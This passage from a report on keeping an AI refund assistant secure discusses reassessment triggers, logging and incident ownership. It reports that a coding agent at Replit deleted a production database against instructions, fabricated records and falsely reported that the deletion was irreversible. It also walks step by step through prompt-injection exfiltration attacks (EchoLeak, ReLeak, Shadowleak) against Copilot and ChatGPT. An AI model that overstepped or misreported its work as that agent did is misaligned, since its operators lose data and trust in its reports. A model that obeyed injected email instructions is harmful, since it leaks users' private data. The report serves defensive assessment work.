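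New reporting rules won't settle the matter soon. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026) describes them as "aimed elsewhere" in *The hardest AI security problems*. They apply to manufacturers of digital products, so a retailer that builds an assistant for its own use would probably have nothing to report.

The remaining possibility is that practitioners overestimate the threat. Criminals who can steal passwords or send fake invoices may not need to learn prompt injection, and until recently few assistants could do anything worth an attacker's time. The low count would then be roughly accurate, but a poor guide to the future because companies are giving agents more access. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 list, and both the vote and the incidents supported the rise. However, a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium,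 as summarised by Help Net Security, describes prompt injection as a recurring cause of production incidents in 2025. This is evidence that the threat is not negligible, although the summary gives no count.

Under-reporting and misclassification probably account for much of the gap, since the databases are badly suited to recording attacks on a single company's system. Defence against copied attacks and a lack of interest from skilled attackers may well account for the rest. OWASP's data can't separate these explanations because public databases don't record failed attempts. OWASP (2026) rightly presents the comparison as a test of community expertise against real incidents, but the explanation for prompt injection's low count remains a hypothesis.

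The retailer can investigate the same question in its own inbox. A reviewer could search three months of stored emails for text addressed to an AI system and for claims of returned goods that the warehouse never scanned, then check how the assistant handled each one. Hundreds of attempts and no wrongful refunds would fit OWASP's explanation. Almost no attempts would suggest that attackers aren't interested yet. Any wrongful refunds that nobody had noticed would be unreported incidents, and the owner who accepted the risk needs to see them.

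## Keeping the assessment valid after deployment

The owner has accepted the refund risk for up to six months, and the assistant may change many times in that period. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, seven release updates daily or faster, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The fastest averaged one release every eight hours. Nobody can repeat a full assessment at that pace, so the retailer has to know which changes undermine which evidence.

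### Events that should trigger a reassessment

| Event | Tests to repeat | Evidence that usually stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, fallback model or filter | Persistent attack set, fresh adaptive attacks, a sample of honest complaints | The map and the results of calling each tool directly |
| Changed system prompt | Persistent attack set and honest complaints; fresh attacks if the edit concerns refunds or how the model treats emails | The map and the direct tool tests |
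| New data source | The map's writer column, then attacks placed in that source | Direct tool tests |
| New or updated tool | Direct calls with an attacker's arguments, every new path on the map, the persistent attack set | Direct tests of tools that share no code or credential with it |
| Wider permission | Direct calls up to the new limit, the worst outcome on each path, the owner's acceptance | The attack success rate, if the model's input is unchanged |
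| Newly published attack | The attack itself and versions adapted to the assistant | Everything, unless the attack succeeds |

A wider permission is the easiest of these to mishandle. Suppose the retailer raises the cap on a single refund from £200 to £500 by editing one number in the code. The model's input is unchanged, so 2% is still the best estimate of how often the tested attacks succeed. But each success can now cost more than twice as much, and the assistant has become a better target. The owner therefore has to reconsider the limit even though the test result hasn't changed.

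A tool that passed its first review can become dangerous in a later release. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that gave agents access to a tool server. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to call language models. People downloaded the compromised release nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. A retailer that installs updates automatically could have been running it before anyone started testing. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates would have avoided that release, though urgent security fixes can't wait as long.

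Small edits need their own testing rule. A team may decide that each of twenty changes to the system prompt is too minor to test, and end up with a prompt that nobody has tested. To prevent this, the team can run the persistent attack set automatically on every edit and do a full reassessment on a fixed date, regardless of what has changed.

### When a provider changes a hosted model without notice

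Any change of model ends the owner's acceptance, even a silent update that nobody at the retailer knows about. The retailer can look for such updates by running its regression comparison every day on the same 200 emails. If two to six decisions normally differ from the day before and one morning 15 do, somebody should repeat the run. If the second run gives a similar result, the retailer should assume the model has changed.

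The 200 emails should include some attacks, since a model can become easier to fool while handling ordinary complaints exactly as before. An attack that works about half the time is more useful than one that almost never works, because a small change in the model shifts the attack's success rate more. If the provider reveals token probabilities, comparing them, as Chauvin and colleagues did, can detect smaller changes.

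Once the retailer suspects a change, the order of work matters:

1. Send all refunds to clerks for approval.
2. Save the test results and ask the provider what changed and when.
3. Run the persistent attack set, then fresh attacks.
4. Check every refund the assistant has made since the last day on which the results matched.
5. Ask the owner to sign a new acceptance or leave the tool off.

The longer the interval between checks, the more harm can go unnoticed. A fraudster who kept the daily total just below the £1,000 limit that triggers the automatic switch-off could take nearly £7,000 before a weekly test ran, but less than £1,000 before a daily one.

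If the provider keeps making unannounced changes, the retailer has a problem with its supplier as well as its testing. The Cloud Security Alliance includes ongoing reassessment of providers in its AISMM, and repeated unannounced changes are a good reason to lower a provider's rating or switch to a provider that lets customers pin a version.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Newly published attacks often target products that a company buys rather than builds. Many security teams learn of them from CVE entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, but not every attack gets an entry, so somebody also has to read researchers' own reports. In January 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the consumer version of its Copilot assistant that allowed an attack called Reprompt, and the flaw had no CVE number, according to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*.

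EchoLeak, which does have a number (CVE-2025-32711), is the best-documented case. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can read. Microsoft's advisory text, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is a single sentence. It describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The detail comes from the security company Aim Security, whose researchers found the flaw, and in particular from Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack went through four stages:

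1. An outsider's email entered the model's context window next to internal documents. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, but the researchers had worded the email as a request to its human recipient.
2. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, the model followed the email and picked out sensitive information that only the employee could read.
3. The model put that information into the web address of an image in its reply. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
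4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. A security policy restricted it to approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. That service carried the data to the attacker's server.

Untrusted text crossed the first boundary, from outside the company into a context with private data. Ravia calls the second stage an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an unprivileged program using a privileged one to reach protected files, which is another case of the confused deputy. At the third and fourth stages, private data crossed back out through gaps in ordinary code. EchoLeak therefore needed failures in both kinds of control, and better code at either of the last two stages would have stopped this particular leak.

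Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's vulnerability database rates it 7.5. Of the 1.8-point difference, 1.1 points come from Microsoft's judgment, which NIST did not share, that the attack affected something beyond the authority of the vulnerable component. Microsoft's answer seems better, since an email from a stranger reached an employee's files.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the advisory on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft didn't explain in the advisory what it had changed. *EchoLeak* describes recent changes that strip the alternative link style and embedded images from incoming external content, and new options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft found no victims among its customers. The CVE entry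 lists no version number because Microsoft hosts the service, so customers can't check whether they have the fix.

The researchers' statements conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would have stopped the attack at its first stage, so an assessor should check it. However, an assistant that ignores customers' emails is much less useful to a sales team.

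### One path closed, the class still open

Researchers had found a similar leak in the same product before EchoLeak, and they have found several since.

| Flaw | Fixed | How the attacker's text got in | How data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in February 2024 | July 2024 | Email | A link with invisible data, which the user had to click |
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | Email | An image loaded through an approved Microsoft service |
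| Reprompt (consumer Copilot) | January 2026 | A link the user clicked | Copilot's exchanges with the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak | By June 2026 | A link the user clicked | A combination with two conventional web flaws |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | September and November 2026 | Email | Bing, automatic file processing, and a code sandbox |

The 2024 case comes from *Trust No AI* (2024). *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) gives the discoverers' account of the flaw of the same name. The three newest attacks are the most telling because the team behind EchoLeak, now working for Cato Networks, found them. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on 3 December. In one, Copilot put data into an image address, which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then fetched. In another, Copilot created a document containing a malicious address, which a Microsoft background service then opened. The third sent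 data out of the sandbox where Copilot runs code, despite the sandbox's network restrictions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers.

EchoLeak and ReLeak both start with a stranger's email in the same context window as an employee's private data. In Cato's tests, Copilot refused a direct order but complied when the researchers presented the same order as a business requirement. According to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot "treated the retrieved content as authority over its actions". The 2025 fix blocked one route for taking data out but did not give the model a reliable way to tell an email's contents from its user's instructions. When EchoLeak became public, Willison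 (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Such fixes still help because each one forces an attacker to find another exit, and Microsoft seems to have closed these before criminals used them. But Cato used AI agents to write and test its malicious prompts, so finding the next exit may be getting easier.

### What "remediated" should mean

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a critical flaw, in about four months and before publication, so it could close the ticket and count the response as a success by conventional measures. A maturity criterion based on closed tickets would give full credit for that fix and for each of the later ones. A stricter criterion might read: "The organisation records a prompt injection finding as remediated only if code outside the model blocks the harm even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, and testers have tried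 every other route by which the same data could leave the system."

A tester can check this without writing an injection. For EchoLeak, the tester would give the display software prepared replies that include an outside image. The replies would link to the image in every style the software can display and through every approved site that fetches other addresses. If any request reaches an outside server, the finding stays open. This test would probably have found the gaps at the third and fourth stages.

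The same test might have caught ReLeak's route through Bing, and the network tests for a sandbox might have caught the route through the code interpreter. The route through documents is harder to catch because the criterion depends on how good the map is. A tester would have tried that route only if the map listed "creates a file" as an output channel and somebody knew that another service opens new files.

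Broader fixes are easier to verify. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon dealt with a leak of this kind in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. This prevents leaks through links, however the links are written, although users lose links they might have wanted. It doesn't prevent leaks through documents or code, so an assessor should still record which channels the fix covers.

If the only change is a reworded prompt or a retrained classifier, the finding should be recorded as "mitigated", with an owner and an expiry date. A customer of a hosted product often can't verify a fix, and should then record it as "fixed by the provider, not verified". Assessors should also count recurrences, which are new findings where the same kind of outsider reaches the same data by another route, because a team with fast fixes and five recurrences has a design problem that doesn't show up in its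 deadline statistics.

### Logs that can reconstruct an incident

After an attack becomes public, a company wants to know whether anyone used it. The SANS Institute asks for structured logs with a trace ID, a label shared by every step of one task, before a company can score 3 on incident response. A 4 also requires records of the agent's reasoning and decisions, and figures on how quickly the company detects and responds to incidents. For one refund, the log needs at least these items:

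| Item | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model, system prompt, code and tool definitions in use |
| Input | Every passage in the context window, with its source and writer |
| Output | The model's complete response, before any filter changed it |
| Tool calls | The arguments, the result of each permission check, and the tool's own response |
| Authority | The person or rule that permitted the action, the agent's identity, the credential and the acceptance in force |

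The list of sources has to come from the software that fetched them. In EchoLeak, the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to refer to it, so an investigator who relied on the sources named in the reply would have missed the email.

Ordinary logs omit the authority for an action more often than any other item, so the returns clerk's homemade agent appears in them under the clerk's name. Separate fields for the person and the agent would distinguish the two only if the agent has its own credential. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel recommends short-lived credentials, among other measures, so that a company can trace and limit each action. If the retailer issues a credential for one conversation, it can trace a refund made with that credential to a particular email.

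Some of the evidence may exist only on the provider's systems. *Shadowleak*, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used hidden text in an email to make the agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and device logs could contain no trace of it. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask which records the provider keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over.

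### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Full logs create a second copy of whatever customers and staff have written. Complaints to the retailer contain home addresses and sometimes medical details, such as an illness that kept somebody from returning a coat in time. An employee may ask an assistant for help with a grievance against a manager who can read the logs. Data protection law in the EU and the UK forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the chance that it might be useful one day is not a good enough reason to keep it.

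Investigators may need prompts from several months back, as the EchoLeak attack shows. The researchers had a working attack in January 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. A company that kept prompts for 30 days could then look back only to 12 May, so it could check little or none of the period before the fix. It would have needed about five months of logs to cover the whole period.

At 10,000 emails a day, keeping full text for six months means storing about 1.8 million emails, compared with 300,000 for 30 days, so anyone who broke into the log would get six times as much. The retailer can reduce this by keeping full text for six months only when the assistant issued a refund or its output contained an outside web address, and for 30 days otherwise. If a tenth of conversations meet either condition, it would hold about 450,000 emails. However, after 30 days it may be unable to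 reconstruct an attack that involved neither a refund nor an outside web address.

The retailer can keep versions, trace IDs and tool calls for longer, with names and addresses replaced by codes, because they contain less personal data. It should encrypt the full text rather than permanently remove names and addresses from it, because a customer's postcode inside an image URL may be the only proof of a leak. It should also record who opens the text and why. The log can point to an email in the existing mailbox instead of copying it, and store a hash to show whether anyone has altered the original. This works only as long as nobody deletes the email.

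### Who owns an incident

Good logs don't help much if two departments each think the other should read them. In the SANS model, Cochran assigns prompt injection, data theft and model theft to the security team, and harmful bias, invented facts and legal liability to legal or risk staff. To score 3 on incident response, a company must define the split between security and reliability in advance.

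OWASP disagrees where a system acts autonomously on production data, the live data a business depends on. It argues that safety and security for such systems can no longer belong to separate teams. Its example is a 2025 failure, with no attacker involved, at Replit, a company that makes a coding agent. Help Net Security recounts that the agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, made up thousands of records, and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. Polygraf AI adds that the agent had legitimate access to the database.

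Under the SANS division, this looks like a reliability incident, because the false records and report are invented facts and nobody broke in. But somebody first had to stop the agent, revoke its access, restore the data and save the logs, which few legal departments can do. As with the CV-screening system's changed verdict, nobody could tell which type of incident it was before investigating.

OWASP's view works much better for the first few hours. The permission that let the agent delete the database by mistake would also have let an attacker delete it through an injection, so removing that permission protects against both. Help Net Security summarises the argument as saying that containing the two problems is the same job, which is right for permissions but less convincing for the rest of the Replit case. An injection detector would have done nothing, and somebody still had to find the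 made-up records and work out who had relied on them. A CV-screening system that unfairly marks down older applicants is even less like a security incident, and the security team probably can't diagnose it. OWASP's claim doesn't extend to that case if the system only advises a recruiter.

Reporting deadlines are another reason for the two departments to start work on an incident together. *Position* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act defines reportable AI incidents by the harm they cause, not by whether they were security failures. Financial firms covered by the EU's DORA rules have four hours to report a major incident, according to Help Net Security. The departments could easily use up that time if they tried to agree on the cause first.

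The retailer can use both views by making ownership depend on what the system did. If an agent's tool call changed, disclosed or deleted anything without proper authority, the security team leads until it has contained the harm and established the cause, with legal and risk staff involved from the first hour. The department where the cause lies then handles the follow-up. This still meets the SANS requirement for defined ownership. Failures without an attacker should also trigger a reassessment of the agent's permissions, using the same direct tool tests that are required when a permission is widened.

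The assessor can test the arrangement by giving both teams the log of a wrongful refund without revealing whether a fake email or an ordinary model error caused it. Within an hour, someone should have switched off the refund tool and saved the full input. If the teams spend that hour deciding who should handle the incident, the company's written assignment of responsibility isn't working in practice.
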